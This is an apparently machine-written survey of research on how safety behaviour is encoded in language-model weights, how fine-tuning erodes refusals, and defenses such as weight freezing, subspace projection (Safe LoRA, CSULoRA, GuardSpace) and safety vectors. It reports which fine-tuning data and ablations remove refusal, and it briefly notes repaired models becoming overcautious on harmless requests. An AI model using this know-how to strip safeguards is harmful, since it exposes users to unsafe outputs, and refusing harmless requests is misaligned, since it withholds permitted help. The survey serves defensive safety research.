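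*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares refusals with answers to science questions, using the Fisher information matrix. Researchers build this matrix from the gradients of many examples, and the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which a small weight change alters the model's answers most. For refusals, the largest eigenvalue made up 49 percent of the sum of the top 64, compared with 27 percent for science answers. The estimated ranks were 8 for refusals and 11 for science answers. Safety is therefore more concentrated than science answering, but not by a wide margin. Part of the gap may arise because refusals resemble one another far more than science answers do.

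The repair experiment is weaker evidence of where safety was located before the damage. All three repaired models answered fewer harmful requests than the originals had, so the example did more than restore what the models had lost. It may also have made them overcautious. When Zhang and colleagues applied the correction too strongly, the model began refusing harmless requests. Their utility tests don't include harmless requests that sound harmful.

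The damaged models probably kept most of what they needed to refuse. Guo and colleagues studied models that had lost much of their safety after training on 100 harmless examples. Refusal words still gained probability through the middle and late layers, but compliant words gained it earlier and ended up more likely. Starting the answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase halved attack success without changing any weights. A repair to such a model only has to make refusal more likely than compliance, so a few directions of weight change can restore refusal by relying on what the model kept.

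### The directions that alignment training moved most

*LoX* (2025) ranks the directions of the weight change from alignment training by size and finds the smallest number of top directions needed to recover the aligned model's safety. It then strengthens those directions to make safety more robust. This treats the top directions as sufficient for safety, but they could also affect much of the model's other behavior.

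Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether such directions are specific to safety, using Qwen 2.5 (1.5B, 3B and 7B), Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 2 7B. They took the top k directions of each aligned-minus-base weight difference as a candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on 20,000 math problems or 4,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs. For each update, they computed the energy-kept ratio, which is the share of the update's squared size that lies inside the subspace.

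One control picked k directions at random from the same aligned-minus-base difference, and the other took its directions from a random matrix. For all three kinds of directions, the energy-kept ratio rose in proportion to the size of the subspace, for both harmful and mathematical updates. By this measure, neither kind of fine-tuning update was concentrated in the directions along which alignment training had changed the weights most.

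The effects on behavior were less consistent. Ponkshe and colleagues tested the aligned model after adding only the part of each update inside the subspace. They measured utility as accuracy on school mathematics, and a judge model scored answers to harmful requests from 1 (least harmful) to 5. For each test, the table gives results for the aligned model alone and with three versions of the update added: the part in a random quarter of the alignment directions, the part in the top quarter, and the whole update.

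| Model | Mathematics accuracy | Harmfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.47, 0.50, 0.53, 0.61 | 1.55, 1.66, 1.80, 2.09 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.61, 0.63, 0.64, 0.72 | 1.47, 1.55, 1.71, 2.16 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.74, 0.75, 0.74, 0.81 | 1.30, 1.44, 1.56, 2.12 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.13, 0.16, 0.21, 0.36 | 2.80, 3.11, 3.29, 4.07 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.20, 0.23, 0.24, 0.30 | 1.74, 1.91, 2.34, 3.41 |

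The top quarter transmitted more harm than the random quarter in all five models, and more mathematics in four. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions strongly affect behavior in general and amplify helpful and harmful learning equally.

"Equally" is a little too strong. In Llama 2 7B, the top quarter accounted for 36 percent of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 10 percent for the random quarter. For mathematics, the figures were 40 and 30 percent. The two larger Qwen models show the same tendency, while Llama 3.2 1B shows the opposite. Some of this is probably noise, because the differences in mathematics are only 1 to 5 percentage points on a test of about 1,300 questions. The top directions clearly carry more than safety, but the results don't rule out a modest bias toward it.

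Aligned-minus-base differences also don't isolate safety training, because they include everything the model learned while becoming an assistant. So Ponkshe and colleagues repeated the work on versions of the two Llama base models that they had tuned for safety themselves, and found a similar pattern. But this tuning made the models only slightly safer. Llama 2's harmfulness score fell from 4.27 to 3.54, compared with 1.74 for the published chat model, and Llama 3.2 1B's fell from 4.13 to 3.41. The subspaces from this tuning are therefore a poor place to look for what makes other models safe.

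### Removing a subspace

Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether removing certain directions from a fine-tuning update takes out the harm and leaves the useful learning. They fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems with 20 percent harmful data mixed in, then used orthogonal projection to remove the part of the update inside the alignment subspace. They report that mathematics accuracy and harmfulness fell together as they removed more directions, and that removing the top alignment directions reduced accuracy faster than removing random ones.

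The tables for this experiment don't match that description. Their captions refer to parallel projection, which keeps the part of the update inside the subspace, and the scores rise as the subspace grows. For Llama 2 7B, a subspace with 1 percent of the directions gives an accuracy of 0.21 and a harmfulness score of 1.77, almost the same as the aligned model's 0.20 and 1.74. With 99 percent of the directions, the scores are 0.28 and 2.74, fairly close to the full update's 0.30 and 3.08. Removing 99 percent of the directions should instead have brought the scores back to the aligned model's.

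The captions are probably right, and the numbers probably come from parallel projection. If the fractions were instead the share of directions left after the removal, the tables would generally show that removing the top directions damages mathematics less than removing random ones, which contradicts the text. The numbers still show harm and utility rising together, but they can't show what happens when the top directions are gone. Behavior doesn't change linearly with the weights, so we can't find the effect of one part of an update by subtracting the effect of the other. The claim about removal therefore rests on the paper's plots.

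Restricting the projection to one layer at a time did not separate safety from useful learning either, in tests on ten layers of the smallest Qwen model. The two smaller Qwen models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed within about a point, and the models refused 3 to 6 percent of harmless requests, so the harmfulness results don't seem to come from broken or overcautious models.

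### Comparing whole subspaces

The safety subspace might also lie outside the top alignment directions. To look for it, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the dominant subspaces of different updates using a measure called mode subspace overlap (MSO). For each of two matrices V and W, they take the fewest left singular vectors (the u's in the decomposition) that hold a chosen share of its energy. These become the columns of Q_V and Q_W, with k_V and k_W columns. The overlap is

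MSO = ‖Q_VᵀQ_W‖² / min(k_V, k_W),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap runs from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 1 when one subspace contains the other. Two random subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an expected overlap of max(k_V, k_W)/d.

For example, in a space with four axes, e₁ to e₄, one subspace might contain every combination of e₁ and e₂, and another every combination of e₁ and e₃. The table of products QᵀQ has a single 1, for the shared axis, and zeros elsewhere, so the overlap is 1/2. The chance level is 2/4, so two random planes in four dimensions would overlap this much on average. In 4,096 dimensions, the chance level would be about 0.0005, so an overlap of 1/2 would be far above chance.

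Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of measure to compare the gradient from one refusal with the average gradient over a large set of refusals. The overlap was 0.75 to 0.94 for three general refusals, which they take as a sign that one example captures most of the safety signal. But an average over many refusals can span far more directions than a single refusal can, and a larger subspace raises the overlap expected by chance. We can't judge how high 0.94 is without knowing that chance level.

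Every pair of updates that Ponkshe and colleagues compared overlapped by more than the chance level they report. If alignment training and harmful fine-tuning push the same safety directions in opposite ways, their subspaces should overlap strongly, because the measure ignores the sign of a change and would give two updates that exactly cancel a score of 1. Instead, the strongest overlap was between mathematical and harmful fine-tuning. The overlap between alignment and harmful fine-tuning was not the strongest in any layer of any model.

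The comparison isn't entirely fair, because mathematical and harmful fine-tuning both start from the same aligned model, while alignment training starts from the base model and is much longer. Updates that start from the same weights may share directions for that reason alone. But a shared starting point can't explain the result for the safety-tuned models, where the strongest overlap was between the mathematics and safety updates, which started from different weights.

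In the last of the four experiments, Ponkshe and colleagues applied the measure to activations. They ran 5,000 mathematics problems and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts through the aligned and fine-tuned models and compared the activations at the last generated token. All three sets of activations overlapped more than chance would predict, and the two harmful sets sometimes overlapped with the mathematics set at least as much as with each other. The result held in the smallest Qwen model when they replaced the mathematics problems with harmless prompts from a dataset about refusal.

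They also repeated all the weight experiments on a Llama 3.2 1B model that they had tuned for safety with direct preference optimization (DPO). The findings were the same, so they are less likely to depend on one method of safety training, though this was a single small model.

### Small directions that matter

None of these experiments rules out a safety subspace. They select or weight directions by size, so they can miss a small direction that has a large effect on behavior.

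Suppose a model's activations have only three dimensions, and harmful and harmless requests each form a cloud of points. Along the first two axes, both clouds have an average of 0 and standard deviations of 10 and 8. Along the third axis, both have a standard deviation of only 0.1, but the harmful cloud has an average of 1 and the harmless cloud an average of −1.

The average squared values along the three axes are 100, 64 and 1.01 in both clouds. The first two axes hold 99.4 percent of the energy, so at a threshold of 99 percent the overlap measure compares a plane with itself and returns 1. The overlap is also 1 at any other threshold, whether it keeps one axis, two or all three. The sign of the third coordinate still separates the clouds almost perfectly, because its average in each cloud lies ten standard deviations from zero. Subtracting one cloud's average from the other's gives (0,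 0, 2), which points along the third axis.

A refusal direction can exist in a model whose harmful and harmless activations occupy the same subspace, and Cao and colleagues' linear probes show that the two kinds of activations can be easy to separate in practice. Ponkshe and colleagues' claim that "safety alignment is not linearly separable in LLMs" therefore goes further than their evidence. In their appendix, they claim only that no stable subspace holds safety alone and survives fine-tuning, and they accept that a given model can have directions that control refusal. Later work tends to cite the broader claim. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026), for instance, describes safety as "highly entangled with general learning".

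The size of a weight change can also be a poor guide to how much it harms safe behavior. For a small weight change Δ, the loss of safe behavior is roughly ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher matrix for safe answers. If Δ has a component of 3 along a direction with a curvature (eigenvalue of F) of 0.01, and a component of 0.1 along a perpendicular direction with a curvature of 100, the larger component adds ½ × 0.01 × 9 = 0.045 to the loss and the smaller one adds ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5. The smaller component does about eleven times as much damage, although it makes up only 0.1 percent of the change's energy (its squared length).

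Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, define safety-sensitive directions by this curvature. A few directions dominate their Fisher matrix for safe answers, but they estimated it from 100 answers, which limits it to at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues. They then computed ΔᵀFΔ for the weight updates from fine-tuning two small models on seven datasets. With full fine-tuning, this score was mostly higher for the datasets that made the models more harmful, including bad medical advice, than for harmless data. One set of instruction-following examples was an exception.

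With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness. It also isn't adjusted for the size of the update, so a dataset that moves the weights further will tend to score higher regardless of direction. Curvature seems a better guide to safety than size, but evidence for a well-defined sensitive subspace is still limited.

The choice of coordinates may also matter. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) offers a proof that searching for the safety subspace in raw activations always leaves some error, while searching among the features of a sparse autoencoder can make the error arbitrarily small. The proof assumes that activations are sparse mixtures of separate concepts, which may hold only approximately in real models. Ponkshe and colleagues note that they tested only linear subspaces.

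### How the positive and negative findings fit together

Wei and colleagues' pruning searches, including ActSVD, selected weights by their importance for refusals. None of the pruning studies ranked weights by how far training had moved them, so these searches can succeed even if safety training hardly changed the weights they find. *SafeSeek* (2026) reports a sparse circuit in Llama 3.1 8B whose removal raised attack success from 0.8 to 96.9 percent, while accuracy on a common-sense test fell only from 53.9 to 52.5 percent. This is compatible with Ponkshe and colleagues' results, because a circuit necessary for refusal doesn't have to align with the largest directions of any update.

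In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) give the most direct evidence on how weight changes relate to the refusal direction. They trained pairs of LoRA adapters (small sets of added weights) for eight professional domains, such as medicine and law. One adapter in each pair learned only the domain, and the other also learned from safety examples. The difference between their weights is the change that makes the second adapter safe.

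In Qwen 2.5 7B, these safety changes from different domains were nearly perpendicular to each other, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028. But their effect on activations was similar across domains. Arazzi and colleagues repaired unsafe adapters with a network they had trained on such pairs. The repair moved activations along the base model's refusal direction by 36.7 units for harmful requests and by only 6.1 for harmless questions from the domain.

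Two perpendicular weight changes can write the same direction into a model's activations. For example, raᵀ and rbᵀ both write the direction r, the first when the input resembles a and the second when it resembles b. They are perpendicular if a and b are. The first could make a model refuse harmful medical requests and the second harmful legal requests, both through the same refusal direction. Real weight changes are spread over many layers, so there are even more ways for different changes to produce the same activations.

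The figure of 0.028 is small but probably not zero, since two random changes to matrices this large, with more than a million entries each, would typically have a cosine within about 0.001 of zero. If every safety change consists of one common part and a separate part for each domain, all at right angles to one another, the common part holds about 3 percent of each change's energy. Some of that common part could be unrelated to safety if the adapters started training from the same random values.

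A component of that size could still matter. One of the networks that Arazzi and colleagues trained to predict the safety changes took steps whose cosine with the true correction was only 0.10, so 1 percent of the energy in each step lay along that correction. The network still lowered attack success by 22 to 51 percentage points across seven models, and the adapters kept about 95 percent of their domain knowledge. Either that 1 percent caused most of the reduction, or quite different weight changes can have the same effect.

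## Keeping fine-tuning away from safety-related weights

If safety behavior depends on identifiable weights or directions, fine-tuning that doesn't change them should preserve it. Researchers have tested this by freezing weights and by projecting updates, which keeps only the part of each update that lies in an allowed subspace. Some of these methods preserve refusals very well, but not all of them work because they located the weights or directions responsible for safety.

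### Freezing weights

Wei and colleagues ranked the weights of Llama 2 7B Chat by importance for refusals, froze the top-ranked ones, and fine-tuned the rest on 10, 50 or 100 harmless instructions with answers. The table shows the attack success rate on plain harmful requests after fine-tuning.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
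| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 19.2% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing safety-related weights helped preserve refusal after fine-tuning on 10 examples, but hardly at all after 50. If the freezing and deletion experiments used the same ranking of weights, even the smallest frozen set contained all the weights that Wei and colleagues had deleted to end refusals. Keeping those weights fixed therefore doesn't protect refusal, even if they are necessary for it.

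Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may create new pathways that bypass the old safety mechanism. Even with two thirds of the model frozen, roughly two billion weights remain free, and they can change the inputs to the frozen weights or outweigh their outputs. Some of the protection after 10 examples may come from training less of the model. Freezing an equal number of random weights would show how much.

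Other studies report more success. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2024), the source of the layer search described earlier, found that freezing a group of consecutive layers during fine-tuning preserved much of a model's safety. Fine-tuning could not change any weights in those layers, whereas Wei and colleagues left about 30 percent of each matrix trainable even in their strictest test.

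Freezing scattered weights can also work better than it did for Wei and colleagues. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* reports a test on a Llama 2 7B model that was tuned for safety and then fine-tuned on another task. With no weights frozen, the attack success rate was 53.8 percent, averaged over plain requests and three kinds of jailbreak. Freezing 10, 30 and 50 percent of the weights lowered it to 34.0, 21.4 and 18.4 percent.

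The training data probably explain part of the difference. General instructions teach a model to do whatever the user asks, while mathematics problems do less to weaken its refusals. When the same researchers trained the published Llama 2 chat model on school mathematics, average attack success reached only 20.8 percent, and freezing important weights lowered it to 9.2 percent. Freezing seems to help when the training is short or only mildly harmful to safety.

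Protecting safety neurons did worse in the same paper. It tested SN-Tune, which it describes as freezing safety-critical neurons, on six models. In all six, attacks succeeded more often than after ordinary fine-tuning. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the success rate was 54.4 percent with SN-Tune and 9.3 percent with ordinary fine-tuning. Freezing some neurons shouldn't make a model less safe than freezing none, so something else probably differed. The researchers chose learning rates separately for each method, which could partly explain the result.

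### Freezing after a change of coordinates

*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning* mainly proposes describing the weights in different coordinates before freezing any of them. Suppose a layer's inputs on harmful requests all lie along the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the layer computes one of its outputs with the weights (1, 2). The response to that direction is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. In the ordinary coordinates, we would have to freeze both weights to be sure to keep that response unchanged.

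We can also describe the two weights by their responses to (0.6, 0.8) and to the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6), which are 2.2 and −0.4. We can then freeze the first response and train only the second. If training raises the second to 0.6, the weights become (1.8, 1.4). Both weights have changed, but the response to (0.6, 0.8) is still 2.2.

The method takes its new directions from a singular value decomposition of the activations on harmful requests and their refusals. It then freezes the coefficients with the largest gradients on refusals. In the safety-tuned Llama 2 model, freezing 10 percent of coefficients this way gave an attack success rate of 14.7 percent, lower than the rate from freezing half the weights in the ordinary coordinates.

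In the published chat model, the new coordinates made less difference. Freezing in these coordinates lowered attack success to 6.9 percent, compared with 9.2 percent for ordinary freezing, but also lowered mathematics accuracy by 1.4 points. Freezing only 1 percent of the coefficients worked as well as freezing 10 percent. Either the important coefficients are extremely concentrated, or changing coordinates alters the training. Changing coordinates could have this effect because common optimizers such as Adam scale the step for each coordinate separately. Training in the new coordinates with nothing frozen would help determine which explanation is correct.

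### Projecting onto alignment directions

Safe LoRA, a 2024 method, corrects a LoRA adapter after training. According to *CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), Safe LoRA builds a subspace from the difference between the aligned and base models' weights, much as Ponkshe and colleagues did. In selected layers, it then replaces the adapter's update ΔW with UUᵀΔW, the part of the update inside that subspace.

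This projection treats an update that strengthens alignment the same way as one that reverses it. For example, subtracting the alignment difference from the weights would undo alignment training completely, yet if U spans the whole difference, this update lies inside the subspace and the projection leaves it unchanged. In Ponkshe and colleagues' tests, the top alignment directions carried both harmful and useful learning, which is another reason for doubt.

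AsFT (2025) applies a similar idea during training. According to Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, it penalizes the part of each update that is perpendicular to the alignment difference. It suppresses this whole part without separately identifying which directions are harmful, although researchers sometimes describe the method as steering away from harmful directions.

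Keeping fine-tuning away from safety-related weights can also suppress useful learning. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning*, AsFT cut attack success in the smaller Llama 2 chat model from 20.8 to 5.3 percent, but mathematics accuracy was only 19.7 percent, compared with 41.2 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. In Qwen 2.5 7B, AsFT improved accuracy by 4 points and left attack success almost unchanged.

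### Projecting away from safety features

SaLoRA (2025) starts from what the model computes on harmful prompts. Zhang, Yang and colleagues describe it as projecting an adapter's added features into a subspace perpendicular to the original safety features. If the columns of U span the safety features in a layer's output, a projection of this kind replaces the weight update ΔW with (I − UUᵀ)ΔW.

This is the same operation that removes a refusal direction from a weight matrix, applied here only to the update. The adapter can no longer weaken or strengthen the safety features in that layer, but it can still write in other directions, including ones that later layers turn into compliance.

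Marchenko Breneur and colleagues compared several methods after training two models on 19,000 harmless instruction-following examples and 1,000 harmful ones. The table includes their own method, CSULoRA, a softer version of Safe LoRA. Each cell shows attack success, then accuracy at following instructions.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.7%, 73.6% | 2.5%, 76.5% |
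| Ordinary LoRA | 60.6%, 83.0% | 48.9%, 84.4% |
| Safe LoRA | 62.1%, 80.9% | 4.0%, 85.1% |
| SaLoRA | 40.6%, 81.6% | 54.6%, 85.0% |
| CSULoRA | 1.7%, 79.2% | 1.4%, 85.8% |

In tests by Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, Safe LoRA worked almost perfectly in Gemma and not at all in Llama, while SaLoRA gave partial protection in Llama and none in Gemma. They used default settings for both methods, so better tuning might help. SaLoRA also did worse than every other method Zhang, Yang and colleagues tried in their setup, and they left it out of their comparison.

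CSULoRA finds the main alignment directions on both the input and output sides of each matrix, then splits the adapter's update into four parts. It keeps the part that lies inside both subspaces and multiplies each of the others by

1/(1 + λ), where λ = E/(E₀ + 0.05E₁).

Here E is the energy (squared size) of the part, E₀ is the energy of the part it keeps, and E₁ is the energy of the whole update.

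For example, suppose the kept part has an energy of 10, the two parts inside only one subspace have 20 each, and the part outside both has 50. The denominator is 10 + 5 = 15. The largest part has a λ of 50/15, so it shrinks to 23 percent of its original size, and the two parts with energy 20 shrink to 43 percent. The update's total energy drops from 100 to about 20, so the update is less than half its original length.

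Some of the gain in safety could therefore come from making the update smaller. Scaling down the whole adapter by the same amount would control for this. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues caution that the alignment subspace is only a proxy and may contain much that is unrelated to safety.

### Preserving outputs on harmful prompts

Other methods don't require identifying which weights are responsible for safety. Let the columns of X be the inputs that reach a layer while the model processes a set of harmful prompts. Fine-tuning changes the layer's weights from W to W + ΔW, so its outputs on those prompts change from WX to WX + ΔWX. If ΔWX = 0, the outputs stay the same.

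To find such updates, researchers compute C = XXᵀ and look for directions v with Cv = 0. These directions are orthogonal to every harmful input, because Cv = 0 makes vᵀXXᵀv, the squared length of Xᵀv, zero, so Xᵀv must be zero. Together they form the null space of C. The method takes an orthonormal basis of this space as the columns of Q, computes the projection P = QQᵀ, and replaces ΔW with ΔWP. Since PX = 0, ΔWPX is zero for any ΔW that training produces.

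In the earlier example, the harmful inputs lie along (0.6, 0.8) and the unused direction is (0.8, −0.6). P has rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36), so it turns an update of (1, 0) into (0.64, −0.48). On the harmful input (3, 4), the projected update contributes 1.92 − 1.92 = 0. On the harmless input (1, 0), it contributes 0.64 instead of 1. The layer can still learn from harmless inputs, but it learns less from those that resemble harmful ones.

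If every matrix that training changes has this property, then on the chosen prompts each layer receives and passes on the same activations as before training. The model would therefore begin its refusal with exactly the same probabilities.

The same argument applies to behaviors other than safety. For example, using requests for poems as the chosen prompts would protect the model's ability to write poetry. The method requires that the chosen prompts leave some input directions unused, but it doesn't require any weight or direction to be used only for safety. It could therefore work even if safety were spread across the whole network.

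In practice the null space is usually approximate. A layer with 4,096 inputs has at most 4,096 independent directions, and 520 prompts of eight tokens each would supply 4,160 columns, which can span all of those directions and leave no exact null space. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, therefore keep the directions along which harmful inputs vary very little, which gives ΔWX ≈ 0.

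### How well null-space protection works

Zhang, Yang and colleagues' own method, GuardSpace, uses a null-space projection during LoRA training. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 1,000 examples, a mix of GSM8K school mathematics problems and harmful examples. The table shows the harmful score, the share of replies to new malicious prompts that a classifier flagged as unsafe. This score was 2.4 percent before fine-tuning.

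| Method | 0% harmful data | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 8.8% | 40.8% | 56.0% | 34.0% | 60.0% |
| Safe LoRA | 8.8% | 22.8% | 36.0% | 33.2% | 40.8% |
| AsFT | 2.4% | 7.2% | 14.4% | 15.8% | 20.8% |
| GuardSpace | 2.8% | 1.2% | 3.6% | 2.8% | 2.4% |

In the main comparison, with 10 percent harmful data, GuardSpace had a harmful score of 3.6 percent, compared with 14.4 percent for AsFT, and a mathematics accuracy of 28.0 percent, compared with 26.0 percent. The two methods protected the model about equally well with no harmful data, but GuardSpace's safety advantage grew as the share of harmful data increased. Its accuracy advantage is less certain, since AsFT was slightly more accurate with 15 and 20 percent harmful data.

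GuardSpace also had the lowest harmful scores in Qwen 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B. However, its mathematics accuracy on Gemma was 70.2 percent, compared with 74.2 percent for AsFT and 77.2 percent for the original model.

GuardSpace's second component comes closer to localization. It multiplies each weight matrix by C, runs a singular value decomposition on the product, and treats the pieces with large singular values as relevant to safety. It freezes those pieces and initializes the adapter from the 128 smallest. The large pieces are less specific to safety than that description implies, because they matter for anything the layer does with a harmful prompt, including processing the English.

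This component provided very little of GuardSpace's protection. Used alone, it reduced the harmful score from 56.0 to 52.0 percent. The null-space projection, which doesn't separate safety-related weights from the rest, reduced the score to 5.2 percent on its own.

The number of prompts mattered much more. A projection built from 120 harmful prompts left a harmful score of 24.8 percent, while using more than about 220 brought it down to between 4 and 6 percent. This fits the idea that the protection comes from covering enough kinds of harmful input. Testing a projection built from harmless prompts would show how much of the protection depends on the prompts being harmful.

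### Constraining activations as well

Peng and colleagues argue that constraining the weights alone is not enough. If a layer's input changes by Δh and its weights by ΔW, the change in its output is approximately

f′(W₀h₀) ⊙ (W₀Δh + ΔWh₀),

where W₀ and h₀ are the original weights and input, f is the layer's activation function and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Constraining ΔW controls only the second term, so the output can still change if the input does.

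However, the input to a layer changes only if something earlier in the network changed. If all the earlier updates satisfy ΔWX = 0 exactly, Δh is zero on the protected prompts. The argument therefore applies when the projection is approximate, when the prompt is new, or when training also changes matrices that the method doesn't project. The last case may describe Peng and colleagues' method, because they define the projection only for the output matrices of the MLP blocks.

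Peng and colleagues add a penalty during training that keeps certain features of the activations on harmful prompts close to their original values. The features come from a sparse autoencoder they trained on a mix of web text and harmful prompts. They report that, across four models, the combined method had the lowest harmful scores of the methods they compared.

*When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) tests a related penalty on guard models, which screen requests for other models. One guard model, Granite Guardian, refused 85 percent of harmful prompts before training on 2,000 harmless instructions and none afterward. With the penalty, it refused 75 percent. But the test had only 20 prompts, and the model trained without the penalty gave neither refusals nor harmful answers, so the training seems to have broken it more generally.

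A second guard model, WildGuard, dropped from refusing 35 percent of harmful prompts to refusing 5 percent, even though its activations for harmful and harmless prompts stayed as well separated as before. Preserving that separation is evidently not enough to preserve refusals, consistent with the earlier findings on recognition.

### Why avoiding sensitive directions might fail

Springer and colleagues argue that the whole approach has a deeper problem, because training can bend toward sensitive directions even if it starts out perpendicular to them. Real updates aren't random. If they were, and safety depended on only 100 directions in a model with billions of weights, training on an unrelated task should almost never disturb safety, because the updates would almost entirely miss those directions.

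The paper measures sensitivity with the Fisher information matrix F. This is the average of ggᵀ over safe answers, where g is the gradient of an answer's log probability with respect to the weights, written as a column. As before, a small weight change Δ then reduces safe behavior by about ½ΔᵀFΔ. There is no term proportional to Δ because the theory assumes that the aligned model already gives ideal safe answers, so a small move in either direction can only make them worse. An appendix uses a weaker assumption.

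Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start of fine-tuning, and let H be the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Springer and colleagues' result depends on three conditions. Low-rank sensitivity requires F to have large eigenvalues in a few sensitive directions and eigenvalues near zero in the rest. Initial orthogonality requires g to have almost no component in the sensitive directions. Curvature coupling requires Hg to have a substantial component there, with a size of at least γ after weighting by the square root of F.

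The theory treats training as a continuous process in which the weights always move against the current gradient. After a short time t, their displacement is

−tg + ½t²Hg + terms of order t³.

The first term has almost no component in the sensitive directions, but the second does, and this quadratic drift has a weighted size of at least ½γt². The loss of safety is about half the square of that size, which gives a lower bound of γ²t⁴/8 if the other terms are negligible. Doubling the early training time multiplies this bound by 2⁴ = 16.

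A model with two weights, x and y, shows the effect. Both start at zero, the fine-tuning loss is −x − xy, and the drop in safety is 4y². At first, only raising x lowers the fine-tuning loss, so training moves along x and safety is unaffected. Once x is positive, raising y also lowers the loss, so training raises y too. After a short training time t, x is about t and y is about t²/2, so the drop in safety is about t⁴. It grows from about 0.0001 at t = 0.1 to about 0.0016 at t = 0.2.

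### Gaps in the argument

The proof of the t⁴ bound leaves a possible error of order t³. When t is small, t³ is larger than t⁴ (a hundred times as large at t = 0.01), so the error could make the bound negative. The bound would then guarantee nothing about early training, which it is supposed to describe.

The three conditions can hold even when safety degrades far more slowly than t⁴. For example, if the loss in safety in the two-weight model is 4(y − x²/2)² instead of 4y², the Fisher matrix at the start is the same, so all three conditions still hold. But the safe region is now a curved valley that bends the same way as the training path, so the loss grows only as about t⁸/16. An appendix to the paper adds a condition on how quickly the sensitive directions may turn, which would exclude this example, but the main result doesn't include that condition.

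Springer and colleagues also didn't measure the t⁴ law. They measured the eigenvalues of F and harmfulness after training, but didn't track how the loss of safety grew over time. They didn't measure the coupling γ in real models, and they describe the second-order calculation as computationally prohibitive.

This explanation may not be necessary for some fast failures. If the first update already has a component in the sensitive directions, the loss of safety grows as t², which is faster than t⁴ at the start. Wei and colleagues' model answered more than half of harmful requests after training on 10 harmless examples, which looks more like an immediate effect. A t⁴ law would better fit a model that stays safe for a while and then fails quickly.

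The paper calls the loss of alignment "structurally inevitable" under its conditions and reports that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful, but its table has two exceptions. Llama 3.2 3B's harmfulness score fell from 1.11 to 1.10, on a scale from 1 to 5, after LoRA training on either dialogue summaries or mathematics.

The overlap score, the estimate of ΔᵀFΔ that Springer and colleagues used to predict which datasets damage safety, also worked less well with LoRA. They suggest two explanations, which they did not test. LoRA may introduce new dominant directions into the weight matrices, so that a Fisher matrix computed before training no longer describes the model well. It may also strengthen the second-order effects that the score leaves out.

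The experimental setup offers other possible reasons. The LoRA runs lasted three epochs (passes through the data) and the full fine-tuning runs only one, so the LoRA models had more time to leave the region where the approximation holds. The researchers also compressed the millions of entries in each matrix to 4,096 random combinations to save computation, which adds noise. The two methods also affected behavior quite differently. One set of instruction examples raised Llama's harmfulness score to 3.70 with full fine-tuning but only to 1.18 with LoRA.

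### Whether projection escapes the problem

The theorem describes training without any projection. In the two-weight model, removing the y component from every update keeps y at zero, no matter how strong the curvature is. With the original loss of 4y², this fully preserves safety. Springer and colleagues still call such protection temporary, because the sensitive directions can change as the weights do.

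The curved valley shows that this can happen. If y stays at zero while x grows, the loss 4(y − x²/2)² becomes x⁴, so the projected path leaves the valley the unprojected path would have followed. A fixed projection away from the initially sensitive directions can therefore fail or even do harm, but Springer and colleagues don't prove that it must fail in real models.

Exact null-space protection avoids the problem on the prompts it covers. If ΔWX = 0 in every changed matrix, the model's outputs on those prompts stay the same no matter how far the weights move or how the sensitive directions turn. GuardSpace's results are consistent with this. The attack success rate stayed near its lowest level through eight epochs with the projection, but rose above 20 percent after six or seven without it.

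GuardSpace builds the projection into the adapter itself, so every update satisfies the constraint. Peng and colleagues project the gradient instead, but an optimizer such as Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately, so the resulting step can still leave the null space. Neither method guarantees anything about a harmful prompt whose activations include directions absent from those of the chosen prompts.

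## Adding safety to a model and merging it with others

The methods in the previous section try to stop fine-tuning from damaging safety. Other methods restore safety afterward by adding a weight change, or merge a safe model with a skilled one to get both safety and skill. These methods need safety to be composable, meaning that each part keeps its effect after a merge without further training. If s is a safety task vector and m is a task vector for mathematics, the merged model θ + s + m should refuse as reliably as θ + s and solve math problems as well as θ + m.

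Separability is a property of the weights, namely whether s and m use different entries or directions. Merging experiments suggest that it often does not guarantee composability, which is a property of the merged model's behavior.

### Restoring safety by addition

In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) introduced RESTA, an early method that restores safety by adding a task vector to a model's weights. The difference between an aligned model's weights and its base model's also includes what the model learned about being helpful. To get a vector that is mostly safety, they instead fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat to answer 100 harmful questions and subtracted the new weights from the original ones, since the two models should differ mainly in whether they refuse.

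RESTA assumes that fine-tuning on a task changes the weights by m − λs, where m is the useful learning, s is the safety vector, and λs is the lost safety. Adding γs makes the total change m − (λ − γ)s. If λ is 0.8, adding half the safety vector (γ = 0.5) reduces the lost safety from 0.8s to 0.3s.

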